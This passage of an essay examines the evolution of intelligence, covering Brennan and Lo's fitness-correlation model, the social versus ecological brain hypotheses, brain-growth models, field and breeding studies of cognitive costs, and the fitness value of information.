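The result changes again if each nest's weather is independent of the others'. In a large group, about three quarters of the valley nests succeed in every generation, so the group grows according to its average number of offspring. The type that always chooses the valley now wins, with an average of 2.25 offspring. Brennan and Lo call risks that affect everyone together "systematic" and risks that affect individuals separately "idiosyncratic". Selection favours the choice that is best for the individual when risks are idiosyncratic, but it may favour a mixture of choices when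 they are systematic.

Brennan and Lo think this explains why many people, when predicting the tosses of a biased coin, guess heads about as often as heads comes up. If the coin lands heads 75% of the time, they are right on 62.5% of tosses, but they would be right on 75% if they always guessed heads. Experimenters have seen similar behaviour in ants, bees, fish, pigeons and primates, which could mean it is very old. The model shows how selection could produce this behaviour, but not that it did. People might also vary their guesses because they suspect a hidden pattern in the tosses. In addition, nothing in a coin-guessing experiment threatens everyone at once.

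### Intelligence as correlation

So far, none of the animals can predict the weather. Brennan and Lo introduce intelligence by letting choices correlate with their consequences. An animal that can sense coming rain will choose the plateau more often when the plateau will be the better site. This ability is measured by ρ, the correlation between an individual's choice and the difference in offspring, x_a − x_b. It is 0 for a mindless animal, 1 for one that always chooses correctly, and negative for one that tends to choose the wrong site. Types with negative ρ die out or become a smaller share of the population.

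When risks are independent between individuals, the average number of offspring is

f·E[x_a] + (1 − f)·E[x_b] + ρ·σ·√(f(1 − f))

where σ is the standard deviation of x_a − x_b. The first two terms are what a mindless animal would get. The last is what it gains from intelligence. That term is zero if f is 0 or 1, because an animal that always does the same thing isn't responding to anything.

For animals with f = 0.75 and separate weather at each nest, the formula comes to 1.875 + 1.125ρ. An animal with a correlation of 0.5 chooses the right site about 81% of the time and has 2.44 offspring on average, while one with a correlation of 1 always chooses the right site and has 3. Animals that always choose the valley average 2.25, so an animal with f = 0.75 does better only if its correlation is above one third.

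If a higher correlation cost nothing, perfect correlation would spread through the whole population. But attention, memory and planning have biological costs, which Brennan and Lo subtract from the correlation. Here is how that works with some invented costs, keeping f at 0.75:

| Correlation | Cost | Correlation after cost | Average offspring |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.05 | 0.35 | 2.27 |
| 0.7 | 0.15 | 0.55 | 2.49 |
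| 1.0 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 2.33 |

Selection would favour the animals with a correlation of 0.7. They make mistakes that a cleverer animal would avoid, but the extra intelligence would lower their fitness overall. This is Brennan and Lo's evolutionary account of bounded rationality, the economist Herbert Simon's idea that people settle for good enough decisions because of their limits. If intelligence had such large drawbacks that no animal could net more than 0.2, animals with f = 0.75 would average only 2.10 offspring, and choosing the valley every time without thinking would be better.

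Several levels of intelligence can also coexist. Suppose some animals have sharper senses and achieve a correlation of 0.9 at a cost of 0.35. This leaves them with 0.55 after costs, so they grow exactly as fast as the animals with a correlation of 0.7, and neither type replaces the other. Brennan and Lo think such ties are almost certain when several biological and environmental factors affect the cost, but that seems too strong. A tie has to be exact, since even a slightly faster-growing type eventually takes over, and nothing in this version of the model restores a tie once a change in costs has broken it. Coexistence would be more secure if each type did better when it was rare, but in the model one individual's choice doesn't affect another's success.

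### Eyes and bacteria

Brennan and Lo's model is narrower than the accompanying definition. When the weather is shared, an animal that moves from f = 0.5 to f = 0.75 raises its long-run growth rate, but they still call it mindless. Thick plumage can also raise a bird's fitness without improving its choices. The broad definition would seem to count both as intelligence, since both are abilities or dispositions that increase genetic success. Requiring a correlation between choices and their consequences excludes both, so that version is the better one to test.

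Even this version of the definition is broad. It includes hearing and eyesight, which Brennan and Lo mention as abilities so closely tied to reproductive success that they became universal, but most people wouldn't call an animal intelligent because it sees well. A bacterium that swims towards food also qualifies if its movements correlate with the food's location, although Brennan and Lo say there is little doubt that a single bacterium is mindless.

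Their best reply is that intelligence comes in degrees and had to start somewhere. They describe positive correlation as a primitive form of intelligence. An eye contributes to it only if the animal uses what it sees to decide what to do. A sharp line between a bacterium's response to food and a crow's search for it would be arbitrary from an evolutionary point of view.

This is a reasonable defence of a continuum, but correlation is a poor measure of an animal's position on it. A reflex could have a correlation of 1 in the one situation it evolved for, while a flexible learner might reach 0.7 in hundreds of situations, including new ones. The model cannot represent this difference because it gives each individual a single choice, whereas Legg and Hutter's requirement of success in a wide range of environments accounts for it.

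Selection can also be mistaken for intelligence. In the 2011 paper, Brennan and Lo describe a population in which individuals choose at random until the environment changes and one action becomes clearly better. Types that favour that action then spread. If generations are short, an observer may think the animals are learning or copying each other, although no individual has changed its behaviour. Brennan and Lo call this a form of learning that happens in the population. To find out whether the individuals are intelligent, the observer would have to watch how each one responds to its surroundings.

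### Explaining success by success

If we define intelligence as whatever helps an animal leave more offspring, then "it left more offspring because it was intelligent" means only that it left more offspring because something helped it do so. *The Futility of Intelligence*, a blog post by the pseudonymous XiXiDu, makes a similar complaint about predictions that an AI system would win some contest by using its superior intelligence. XiXiDu suggests replacing "intelligence" with "magic" and checking whether the sentence becomes any less informative.

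A commenter replied by comparing "intelligent" with "fast". Saying that a cheetah won a race because it was fast is informative, because it might have won through a head start or because its rivals weren't trying. Likewise, saying that General Lee won battles because he was intelligent rules out larger numbers, better technology and luck. These explanations are informative even if we don't go on to explain the cheetah's speed by its muscles and Lee's intelligence by his brain.

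The comparison with a cheetah's speed works because we can measure that speed without knowing who won the race. If "fast" meant "having whatever wins races", saying that fast animals win races would explain nothing. Another commenter pointed out that it is hard to tell ability from luck by results alone. If equally skilled generals each fight four even battles, on average one in sixteen will win all four. Animals with the same abilities will likewise leave different numbers of offspring by chance.

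Brennan and Lo can avoid circularity by relying on the correlation. A researcher could record the weather and the nest sites, and measure how often each animal chose the right site, before counting any young. The prediction that the better choosers will have more young could then prove false, for example because their senses use too much energy or because predators prefer the valley. Under the broad definition, the researcher has nothing comparable to check in advance.

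Some dependence on fitness remains, because the researcher can't say which choice was right without knowing that a dry nest leads to more offspring. But the researcher can establish this about nests in general without knowing which animals are clever. The objection therefore refutes the slogan that intelligence is whatever raises fitness, but not the model.

### Contraception

Contraception is a harder case, because the better someone is at avoiding pregnancy, the worse they do on this measure. A woman who doesn't want children might learn how fertility works, compare methods, and use one correctly for years. Her choices would have a strong negative correlation with their reproductive consequences. A woman with the same wishes who chose at random would have a correlation of zero, so she would count as more intelligent.

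A defender could say that the definition refers to past environments. Learning how things work and planning ahead presumably helped people's ancestors raise children, so these abilities still count as intelligence when someone uses them to avoid having children. This gives the right answer about contraception, but it changes the definition. Intelligence becomes a set of abilities that selection once favoured, and we have to identify those abilities before we can say who has them. The new definition also excludes abilities that selection never favoured. If a person somehow acquired an excellent memory that none of their ancestors had, it would surely make them better at solving problems, but it wouldn't count as intelligence.

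Another reply is to accept the result, since Brennan and Lo want to explain how decision-making evolved, and a technical term doesn't need to match ordinary usage in every case. But by Carnap's standards, a new definition should stay close enough to the old meaning to be about the same thing, and one that ranks careful planning below guesswork doesn't. "Adaptive behaviour" would be a clearer name for what they measure.

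### Carrying out adaptations

The contraception case is awkward because people don't aim at fitness, even though selection shaped them. Yudkowsky's essay *Adaptation-Executers, Not Fitness-Maximizers*, which builds on a phrase from Tooby and Cosmides, explains this by comparing an organism to a Phillips screwdriver. The designer meant it to turn screws, but that purpose was in the designer's mind and not in the tool. The screwdriver therefore won't change shape to fit a flat-head screw, and a murderer may use it as a weapon or a child may use it as a chisel.

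Taste buds had no designer, but they don't adjust to new conditions. People still like ice cream, which has more sugar, fat and salt than anything their ancestors could find. Yudkowsky remarks that anyone who deliberately tried to maximise their genetic fitness would never eat a cookie unless they were starving.

Yudkowsky thinks it is not quite right to say that people do whatever would have spread their genes in a hunter-gatherer society. Nobody asks what would have worked for their ancestors, and many of the things people now do had no equivalent then. Tooby and Cosmides give the underlying reason in a passage that the LessWrong Wiki quotes. Selection can only make some inherited dispositions more common than others, according to how they worked out in earlier generations. It cannot adjust one organism's behaviour to suit a particular situation.

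A nesting animal with f = 0.75 has inherited a tendency to choose the valley three times out of four, without calculating a growth rate. Suppose the climate changes and rain becomes as common as sunshine used to be. The best f is now 0.25, which would let the population multiply by 1.71 per generation as before. Animals that keep to f = 0.75 multiply by 0.987 and slowly die out, although the same behavior made their ancestors successful. If no animals with a lower f are left, selection cannot rescue the population unless mutation produces some.

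An intelligent animal might notice the rain and change its behaviour, so intelligence can partly make up for an outdated disposition. But the animal would still be pursuing whatever it wants. If it wants dry nests, its fitness will probably improve as well. If it wants something that no longer reliably improves fitness, such as sugar, greater intelligence may only help it get more of it.

How many children people have depends on their wishes, money, education and access to contraception as well as on their ability, so the link between test scores and number of children may vary. Suppose high scorers had more children than average in one country and fewer in another, or that the link were positive for men and negative for women. If intelligence were whatever raises fitness now, the same skill at reasoning would count as intelligence in one country and as its opposite in the other, or as intelligence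 in men but not in women. It makes more sense to say that the skill is the same and its effect on reproduction varies.

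## Did intelligence evolve to outdo rivals, and what does it cost?

Selection could favour intelligence only if it helped people's ancestors reproduce, whether or not it helps people reproduce today. It probably had to help a lot, because brains use a lot of energy. González-Forero (2024), in *Evolutionary–developmental (evo-devo) dynamics of hominin brain size*, uses an upkeep figure of 313 megajoules per kilogram per year for human brain tissue and 30 for most of the rest of the body. At those rates, a 1.3-kilogram brain in a 50-kilogram woman takes about a fifth of her body's upkeep energy, although it makes up less than 3% of her weight. Brains in the human lineage tripled in size over about four million years. McElreath (2018), in *Sizing up human brain evolution*, mentions that the brain's fast early growth may also delay the growth of the body, which leaves children small and vulnerable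 for longer.

Researchers disagree about which problems intelligence evolved to solve, and so about which benefits outweighed these disadvantages. Some point to competition with rivals of the same species, and others to getting food or learning socially. Rivalry always matters in one sense, because relative fitness determines which traits spread. But an animal can leave more offspring than its neighbours by finding more nuts, without having to outwit them.

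### Rivals, food and learning from others

The psychologist Nicholas Humphrey proposed in 1976 that the hardest problems for apes and monkeys were one another. Finding leaves and fruit seemed to him to require less intelligence than these animals have. Companions are harder to deal with than trees because they have their own aims and react to what an animal does. If cleverer animals did better in the group, each generation would face cleverer companions, and the pressure to be clever would continue. Alison Jolly had made a supporting observation a decade earlier. The lemurs she studied were worse than monkeys at handling objects but had about equally good social skills.

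Richard Byrne and Andrew Whiten collected evidence for this view, particularly on deception and alliances, in their 1988 book *Machiavellian Intelligence*. Robin Dunbar, an evolutionary psychologist, put more weight on keeping track of relationships, including friendly ones. His social brain hypothesis predicts that primates living in larger groups will have a larger neocortex, the brain's outer layer, relative to the rest of the brain.

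Ecological explanations hold that larger brains evolved to solve problems in the physical environment, such as getting food. Ripe fruit is scattered and available only briefly, and some foods must be dug up or cracked open. If so, diet and the distance an animal travels should predict brain size better than group size does.

The biologist Richard Alexander combined the two ideas. He thought people's ancestors became so good at coping with predators, hunger and weather that the main danger to them was other people. In 2005, Mark Flinn, David Geary and Carol Ward developed this account, describing an arms race between coalitions. Rival groups kept improving, unlike a problem such as cold, which a group could learn to solve once. The account predicts that competition between people mattered more and more as brains grew.

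According to the cultural intelligence hypothesis, large brains were an advantage because they let people learn skills from others that they could not have invented alone. Esther Herrmann and colleagues tested this in 2007 by giving the same set of tasks to chimpanzees, orangutans and two-year-old children. The children did about as well as the chimpanzees on tasks about space, quantity and causes, but much better on tasks that involved learning from others or understanding them. Muthukrishna, Doebeli and colleagues (2018), in *The Cultural Brain Hypothesis*, model how culture could drive the growth of both brains and groups. If they are right, large brains and large groups could go together even if nobody was trying to outwit anyone.

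### Comparing brain sizes

Most tests of these explanations compare living species. In 2017 Alex DeCasien, Scott Williams and James Higham examined more than 140 primate species and found that diet predicted brain size but measures of social life did not. Fruit eaters had larger brains than leaf eaters of similar body size.

Later comparisons also mostly favour ecology, though less clearly. In *Why big brains?*, Chambers, Heldstab and O’Hara (2021) found that diet consistently predicted brain size in primates, with some evidence for sociality too. In carnivores, home range size stood out as a predictor. *Linking the evolution of two prefrontal brain regions* reports that primates that travel further each day have larger brains. Population density, used as a proxy for social complexity, had a weaker effect on the whole brain but mattered about as much as travel in one region at the front of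 the brain. In *Sociality, ecology and developmental constraints predict variation in brain size across birds*, Hardie and Cooney (2022) found effects of social bonds and territoriality across 1,886 bird species, but these were the opposite of what the social brain hypothesis predicts.

These correlations are weak evidence about causes. Living in large groups may favour large brains, or large brains may make such groups possible. A fruit diet may require intelligence, or only supply the energy for a brain that grew for some other reason. Studies also measure brains differently. *Socioecological complexity in primate groups and its cognitive correlates* found 44 comparative studies, some using brain size relative to body size, some the proportion of neocortex, and some absolute volume. None of these is a direct measure of intelligence.

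### A model of human brain growth

González-Forero and Gardner (2018), in *Inference of ecological and social drivers of human brain-size evolution*, built a model that predicts brain and body size in kilograms and looked for the conditions under which its predictions match those of modern humans.

Each female in the model divides her energy between growing her brain, her reproductive tissue and the rest of her body. Some of the brain's energy goes into learning and remembering skills, which help her get more energy for growth and offspring. The division of energy at each age evolves until no other division would leave more offspring, given what everyone else is doing. González-Forero and Gardner took the energy requirements of tissues mainly from published measurements. They tried every mixture of four kinds of challenge to see which came closest to the adult size of *Homo sapiens*.

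| Challenge | Example | Share in the best match | Effect of facing more of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ecological | Foraging alone | 60% | Larger brain |
| Cooperative | Foraging with a partner | 30% | Smaller brain |
| Competition between groups | Two partners against two others | 10% | Usually a smaller brain |
| Competition between individuals | Outwitting a peer | About 0% | Larger or smaller, depending on how learning pays |

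In the best match, the adult brain weighs 1.28 kilograms, close to the 1.31 observed in women. The percentages are shares of the challenges that an individual faces, not of the brain's growth, so cooperation does not account for 30% of the human brain. In the model, cooperation makes brains smaller, because someone who can rely on a partner's skills can put less into developing her own. For Neanderthals, whose brains were larger, the model gives 80% ecological challenges and 20% cooperative ones.

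When everyone becomes more skilled, rivals are harder to beat, so the extra skill brings in little extra energy, whereas a nut is no harder to crack when foragers become cleverer. Competition between individuals can produce large brains in the model, but with bodies that are too small. With more competition, large brains can stop being an advantage, and individuals do better by reproducing early instead of putting energy into growth. The arms race that Humphrey and Alexander described can therefore start in the model, but it doesn't lead to brains and bodies of human size.

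Ecological challenges were not enough either. Human-sized brains evolved only when learning had weakly diminishing returns, meaning that someone who already had many skills still gained a good deal from learning more. González-Forero and Gardner suggest that culture might have made this possible, since a skilled person can keep learning from what others know.

McElreath admires the method but points out that the model leaves out cultural change, so any link to the cultural hypothesis is speculative. He also notes that some of the model's predictions depend on details such as exactly how skill turns into reproductive success, and that we can learn little about intelligence in other species from a model of human brains.

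The larger gap seems to me to be the treatment of rivalry, because success in every challenge brings only energy. The females reproduce without mating, so nobody competes for mates, and status matters only if it brings food. The near-zero share for competition between individuals is therefore evidence against the idea that people evolved large brains to outwit one another over food, but much weaker evidence against a role for social rivalry in general.

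González-Forero and Gardner chose the mixture of challenges to produce the close match in adult size, so the match is also less impressive than it looks. Fossils offer a more independent test, and *Why did the human brain size evolve?* (González-Forero and Gómez-Robles, 2025) reports mixed results. The modelled path to *Homo sapiens* fits the fossils fairly well, but in the model *Homo heidelbergensis*, a later relative of ours, reaches its full brain size much too early. The modelled brain of *Homo habilis*, an early member of our genus, swings between 400 grams and almost a kilogram before it settles. The researchers also have almost no evidence of how these species divided their time. Tentatively, ecological challenges tend to take up a larger share in later species, the opposite of what Alexander's account predicts.

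### Could the large brain be a by-product?

In his 2024 follow-up, González-Forero traced how the brain grows over evolutionary time in the model, and found that selection does not act on it directly. Survival is the same for everyone, and fertility depends only on the number of mature ovarian follicles, the structures that release eggs. In simplified form, brain size changes according to

change in brain size = m × Σ (C × S)

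- m is the supply of mutations, and Σ adds up the results over all ages.
- C is the genetic covariance between brain size and follicle number at a given age. It is positive if mutations that enlarge the brain also tend to increase the number of follicles at that age.
- S is the strength of selection for more follicles at that age.

If C is zero at every age, the brain does not evolve. Difficult ecological challenges and lasting returns to learning make C positive for follicles late in development, so selection for fertility also increases brain size. González-Forero and Gómez-Robles therefore call human brain size a spandrel, Stephen Jay Gould and Richard Lewontin's term for a by-product of selection for something else.

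This result follows from the assumption that only follicles affect fitness directly, as González-Forero and Gómez-Robles acknowledge. A model in which skill also helped people survive would include direct selection for skill. The term "by-product" also makes the result sound more radical than it is. Early on, a slightly larger brain usually raised fitness, though only through its effects on other traits. Hearts also raise fitness only through their effects on the rest of the body, and pumping blood is still their evolved function. More surprisingly, by the end of the process brains had become slightly larger than was best for fitness, and they did not shrink back. They still supported learning and memory, but their full size was not an adaptation.

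### How could selection favour handling new situations?

The skills in González-Forero's model are all ways of getting energy. People also use their intelligence on problems that none of their ancestors faced, which is harder to explain.

Cosmides and Tooby, in *Unraveling the Enigma of Human Intelligence*, distinguish dedicated from improvisational intelligence. Dedicated intelligence solves a fixed set of problems that a species has met repeatedly. A tick drops from its tree when it smells butyric acid, which mammals give off, and usually lands on one. Improvisational intelligence can also use facts that are true only in one place or for a short time. A !Kung San hunter in southern Africa, for example, tips arrows with a poison found only in the larvae of one local beetle species, and no other animal gets its food in a comparable way.

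Improvising gives people a great advantage over prey and predators. An antelope species needs many generations to evolve a defence against a new weapon, while people can invent another weapon within a lifetime. This kind of intelligence helps people outdo rivals, but many of those rivals belong to other species.

It is hard to explain how an ability to handle new situations could evolve, because selection builds mechanisms for conditions that recur over many generations and in many places.

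The puzzle is harder because a mind without built-in assumptions has too many possibilities to consider. Ten options at each of five steps make 100,000 possible plans, but only 243 remain if built-in knowledge narrows the options to three at each step. Cosmides and Tooby argue that this is why evolved minds consist mostly of specialised mechanisms.

Their partial answer is that a mind with many specialised mechanisms can treat a new situation as a new combination of familiar elements. It can see the same man as a physical object, an animal, somebody's son or a person with beliefs, and each description suggests different things to do. It also needs to keep track of where and when facts apply, so that it doesn't misuse those that are true only locally.

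Koenigshofer (2017), in *General Intelligence*, looks for the recurring conditions at a more abstract level. He criticises the psychologist Satoshi Kanazawa's view that general intelligence is an adaptation to novelty. One of Kanazawa's examples is a fire started by lightning striking a tree near a camp. Koenigshofer replies that only the details are new. Fires have always spread and destroyed what was in their path, and a person who has seen water or dirt put out one fire can try it on the next. Over many generations the details of such events average out, but it remains true that some events cause others, some tend to occur together, and some things resemble each other. On his account, selection built mechanisms for reasoning about these relations (causality, covariation and similarity), and the same mechanisms also work on problems that look completely new.

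I think this convincingly explains how improvisation could evolve, but it is less helpful for explaining why people have so much more of it than other animals. Every environment has causes and effects, so every species has had the same reason to evolve causal reasoning. Koenigshofer points out that general intelligence exists in many species. To explain the differences between them, we would also have to know what each species gave up for it and how much it gained.

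Improvising probably has by-products of its own. It often requires temporary goals that have no value in themselves, such as playing the fool to hide one's identity. Cosmides and Tooby note that a mind able to adopt such goals can also pursue goals that don't improve fitness. The ability to play chess or prove theorems may have arisen this way, since it is hard to see how either could have helped our distant ancestors.

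Cosmides and Tooby also doubt that social competition alone explains human intelligence. Some autistic people have trouble working out what others want but are very good at reasoning about physical causes. This suggests that the two abilities are partly separate in people today, but it doesn't show which one drove the growth of the brain. A better reason for doubt is that hunter-gatherers' understanding of plants, animals and tools is as unusual among species as their social skill.

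### Does cognition pay in the wild?

Field studies can at least show whether living animals with better cognition have higher fitness. Mountain chickadees, small birds of western North America, are a good test case because the benefit of good memory should be easy to identify. Each bird hides tens of thousands of pieces of food in autumn and has to find them again in winter.

Researchers in the Sierra Nevada test the spatial cognition of mountain chickadees by fitting them with electronic tags and setting up groups of feeders that can read the tags. Only one feeder in each group opens for a given bird, and the researchers count how many wrong ones it visits before the right one. *Natural Selection and Spatial Cognition in Wild Food-Caching Mountain Chickadees* (2019) found that young birds that learned the location better were more likely to survive their first winter. Welklin, Sonnenberg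 and colleagues then tracked the lifespans of 227 birds over more than a decade and reported in *Spatial cognitive ability is associated with longevity in food-caching chickadees* that those with better spatial cognition lived longer. The birds with the best spatial abilities may leave 14 more offspring than those with the worst, equivalent to two extra breeding seasons at an average clutch of seven eggs a year.

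A healthy bird might both learn faster and live longer, so the correlation does not prove that better memory helps birds survive. But other evidence suggests that it does. Birds at higher elevations, where winters are harsher, have better spatial learning and a larger hippocampus, a part of the brain involved in spatial memory. Selection also requires cognition to be heritable. *The heritability of spatial memory and caching behaviour in a food-storing bird* (Vámos, McCallum and Shaw, 2025) reports mixed evidence for this in wild animals, but *Small scale, elevation- and environmental-related differences in life history strategies* describes a strong genetic basis for spatial cognition in chickadees.

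The chickadees' memory helps them survive winter more than compete with one another. Australian magpies provide better evidence for the social explanation. In a 2018 study, Benjamin Ashton and colleagues tested 56 wild magpies from 14 groups of 3 to 12 birds on inhibitory control, learning a colour rule, relearning it after a switch, and spatial memory. A single score accounted for 64% of the variation in performance across the four tasks. Birds from larger groups scored higher, and females with higher scores also bred more successfully.

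When Ashton and colleagues tested young magpies repeatedly, the link between group size and intelligence appeared as the birds grew up. Living with many companions may therefore develop a bird's abilities during its life, so the link need not come from selection. Intelligence would still be partly social in origin, but through individual development rather than Humphrey's arms race.

Among southern pied babblers, which also live in groups, higher scorers by contrast raised fewer fledglings. Most of the relationships between cognition and fitness that Madden and colleagues reviewed were not statistically significant. I would therefore not generalise from the magpies or the chickadees to clever animals in general. Carrie Branch, one of the chickadee researchers, told All About Birds that people are wrong to think "smarter is always better".

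### What learning and large brains cost

Researchers who study wild animals have trouble separating the disadvantages of intelligence from the effects of everything else in an animal's life. Experimenters can separate them by breeding animals for better learning or larger brains and seeing what else changes.

In the early 2000s, Frederic Mery and Tadeusz Kawecki bred fruit flies for learning ability. They let flies lay eggs on orange or pineapple jelly, one of which contained bitter quinine. Later they offered both jellies without quinine and bred the next generation from eggs laid on the one that had not been bitter. Flies that remembered which jelly had been bitter contributed more offspring, and within about 15 generations the selected lines had become better learners.

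When food was short, larvae from the selected lines competed less well against a standard strain than larvae from unselected lines did. The larvae had no use for the ability to remember which jelly was bitter, so the disadvantage seems to come from having the ability and not only from using it. Using it can also be harmful. In a later experiment, Mery and Kawecki deprived flies of food and water, and those that had formed long-term memories died sooner.

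In a study published in 2013, Alexander Kotrschal and colleagues selected guppies for large or small brains relative to their bodies. After two generations, the two sets of lines differed by about 9% in relative brain size. Large-brained females did better on a task that required learning to tell different numbers of objects apart. But the large-brained fish had smaller guts and produced about 19% fewer offspring in their first brood.

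In a second experiment, the researchers released guppies from both sets of lines into artificial streams with a predatory fish. Large-brained females survived better than small-brained ones, but brain size made no difference among males. Larger brains might therefore be an advantage for females where predators are common and a waste where they are rare.

These experiments are better evidence of a trade-off than the field correlations, because the researchers chose which animals bred. They support the penalty that Brennan and Lo subtract from intelligence in their model, although the penalty may differ between laboratory and wild animals. The fly results are also a reason not to equate intelligence with competitive advantage, since the better learners were the weaker competitors.

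### Why is high intelligence rare?

In 1995 the evolutionary biologist Ernst Mayr and the astronomer Carl Sagan debated whether it was worth searching for radio signals from other civilisations. Mayr thought the search would almost certainly fail, because only one of the perhaps 50 billion species that had lived on Earth had developed the kind of intelligence needed to build a civilisation. Eyes, by contrast, had evolved independently at least 40 times. Millions of species get along well without high intelligence, and Mayr concluded that either selection does not favour it or it is extraordinarily difficult to evolve.

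Sagan replied that, other things being equal, it is better to be smart than stupid. He saw an overall trend towards greater intelligence in the fossil record, and he thought intelligence had many chances to arise elsewhere, given the number of planets and the time available. Beings on other planets would not have to repeat the steps of human evolution to become intelligent.

Mayr's count is weaker evidence than it looks. The first species on a planet to ask why high intelligence is rare will always find that it is the only one, even if others would have followed in another 50 million years. When he compared intelligence with eyes, he also held intelligence to a much higher standard. If he had counted animals that can solve unfamiliar problems, he would have had to include at least apes and crows, whose last common ancestor lived some 300 million years ago and was probably much less clever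 than either.

But other things are rarely equal, as the flies and guppies show. A little more intelligence has immediate drawbacks, and its benefit depends on how the animal lives. Cosmides and Tooby think the drawbacks of relying on improvisation are so great that only one lineage in four billion years has met the conditions for it. The conditions in González-Forero's model are also demanding, since brain size can collapse if the ancestors' bodies were too small, even where ecological challenges are common and learning remains beneficial. If this is roughly right, Mayr had a better case that high intelligence is hard to evolve than that selection does not favour it.

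## How much is better prediction worth?

Mountain chickadees with good spatial memory probably live longer because they can predict where they will find food. Field studies can show that better prediction helps these birds, but not how much an improvement of a given size should help. *The fitness value of information* (Donaldson-Matasci, Bergstrom and Lachmann, 2010) proves that, in a simple kind of environment, a cue can increase a lineage's long-run growth rate by at most the amount of information it carries about the environment.

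They use mutual information, which is how much, in bits, knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. Uncertainty itself is called entropy. If the environment is in state e with probability p(e), its entropy is

H = −Σ p(e) × log₂ p(e)

Two equally likely states have an entropy of 1 bit, and four have 2 bits. The mutual information between a cue and the environment is the environment's entropy before the cue arrives minus its average entropy afterwards.

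### Two seasons and a forecast

Suppose each year is equally likely to be wet or dry. The seedlings of an annual plant can develop to suit either wet years or dry years, and seedlings of the wrong type die. Without a forecast, a lineage does best if half its seedlings develop each way, so half survive every year.

A rival lineage can sense a cue, such as the temperature in early spring, that predicts the season correctly 90% of the time.

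1. After the cue, the remaining uncertainty is −0.9 × log₂ 0.9 − 0.1 × log₂ 0.1, or about 0.47 bits. The cue therefore carries about 0.53 bits.
2. The informed lineage does best if 90% of its seedlings develop to suit the predicted season and 10% to suit the other one.
3. When the cue is right, 90% of them survive, 1.8 times the uninformed lineage's rate. When it is wrong, 10% survive, which is a fifth of that rate.
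4. In ten typical years the cue is right nine times and wrong once. The informed lineage therefore grows 1.8⁹ × 0.2 ≈ 40 times as large relative to its rival. That is a factor of about 1.44 per generation, which is 2 to the power of 0.53.

A lineage that relied completely on the cue would do twice as well as the uninformed one until the first wrong forecast, which would kill all its seedlings.

| Accuracy of the cue | Information in bits | Growth per generation, relative to no cue | Relative size after ten typical generations |
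|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | × 1 | 1 |
| 60% | 0.03 | × 1.02 | 1.2 |
| 75% | 0.19 | × 1.14 | 3.7 |
| 90% | 0.53 | × 1.44 | 40 |
| 99% | 0.92 | × 1.89 | 585 |
| 100% | 1 | × 2 | 1,024 |

A perfect forecast removes all the uncertainty, so no cue can be worth more than the entropy of the environment. Brennan and Lo's nesting animals also fit this rule. If it is sunny three quarters of the time, the weather has an entropy of 0.81 bits. The best animals without a forecast multiply by 1.71 per generation and perfectly informed ones would multiply by 3, a ratio of 1.75, or 2 to the power of 0.81.

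The same mathematics applies to gambling. In 1956 John Kelly considered a gambler who splits their money between the horses in each race and reinvests the winnings. Kelly linked the mutual information between a tip and the winning horse to the most that the tip can add to the growth of the gambler's wealth, as *Minimal informational requirements for fitness* (Moffett and Eckford, 2021) describes. A lineage spreads its offspring over possible seasons much as the gambler spreads money over horses.

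### When a bit is worth less, or more

The exact match between information and growth depends on several assumptions:

- Everyone in a generation faces the same season and receives the same cue.
- Each year's season and cue are independent of those in other years.
- The lineage can match its bets to the probabilities, both with and without the cue.
- Sensing the cue costs nothing.

The third assumption explains why the result doesn't depend on what the cue is about. *The value of information in signals and cues* (Lachmann, 2013) gives the example of a lion that learns where an ant is. The lion gets as many bits of information as a beetle that eats ants would, but it gains little or nothing from them because it was never hedging its bets about ants.

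The third assumption can also fail when the wrong choice isn't fatal. In one of Donaldson-Matasci and colleagues' examples, the right type leaves 5 offspring in one season and 3 in the other, and the wrong type always leaves 1. If the seasons are equally likely, a perfect forecast carries 1 bit but multiplies growth by only 1.56, so its value is 0.65 bits. They prove that when everyone shares the cue, its value never exceeds the mutual information.

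Prediction can be worth more when individuals don't share a cue. Suppose each seedling follows its own reading of the spring temperature, and one in ten misreads it. Then 90% survive every year, and growth is 1.8 times that of the uninformed lineage, instead of 1.44 times. Each seedling still gets 0.53 bits of information, but growth is higher because the mistakes no longer affect every seedling in the same year.

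*Internal cues for optimizing reproduction in a varying environment* (Law and Xue, 2023) found a similar advantage in a model of dormant seeds. Bad spells in the model last about five years, and a seed that germinates during one leaves no offspring. Selection removes seeds that germinate at the wrong time, so the ages of the remaining seeds become correlated with how long the bad spell has lasted. A lineage grows faster if its seeds' chance of germinating depends on their age. Using age also increases growth more than a shared outside cue carrying the same amount of information would, and it doesn't require a sense organ.

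### Information that harms its holder

An animal can usually ignore a useless cue, so a cue that takes no effort to get should do no harm on average. This reasoning can fail when other agents respond to what the animal knows. In Lachmann's example, two females choose between two males of different quality. One female chooses first, and the other sees her choice.

| | Fitness of each female |
|---|---|
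| Alone with the better male | 5 |
| Alone with the worse male | 1 |
| Sharing the better male | 2 |
| Sharing the worse male | 0 |

If neither female can tell which male is better, the second does best by taking the male that the first left. Each gets the better male half the time, for an average fitness of 3. If the first female can tell them apart, she picks the better male, and the second does best by joining her, because sharing him gives 2 and taking the other gives 1. The first female's ability to tell the males apart therefore lowers both females' average fitness from 3 to 2.

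She would be better off if she could commit to choosing at random. But if her rival went back to taking the other male, she could raise her fitness from 3 to 5 by secretly using what she knew. Each is therefore still tempted to use such knowledge, even though it leaves both worse off once they have adjusted to it, just as greater ability leaves the sharp trader worse off when people distrust him.

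### Paying for accuracy

Moffett and Eckford subtract a penalty for sensing from growth, much as Brennan and Lo subtract a penalty for intelligence from the correlation. Moffett and Eckford show that, under fairly general conditions, there is a single best amount of information if each extra bit increases the penalty by more than the one before.

For example, suppose that in the two-season case, using a cue reduces the gain by the square of the number of bits it provides. A cue with 0.5 bits, which is right about 89% of the time, then adds 0.5 and subtracts 0.25. A perfect cue adds 1 and subtracts 1, so a lineage that used it would do no better than one that ignored the seasons. Delay also limits the value of a cue. Law and Xue point out that by the time an organism has developed the right trait, the environment may have changed again.

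It also matters which facts an animal learns. *When Does Less Information Pay?* (Shtraukh-Adamsky, Adamsky and colleagues, 2026) analyses a world with four equally likely states. We can picture these as berries that are red or blue and large or small, with only the red ones edible. An animal that notices only colour has 1 bit of information and never makes a mistake. Another can tell large red berries from large blue ones but can't tell small ones apart. It has 1.5 bits on average but is right only 75% of the time.

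The comparisons covered every pair of ways to group the four states, scored on three yes-or-no questions and their combinations. The grouping with more information did better in 296 comparisons and the one with less did better in 60. The rest were ties or involved equal amounts of information. Adding a distinction while keeping the old ones never lowered the best possible score, before any deduction for resources used. A grouping with less information does better here only when its information is more relevant or it uses fewer resources.

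### Does fitness beat truth?

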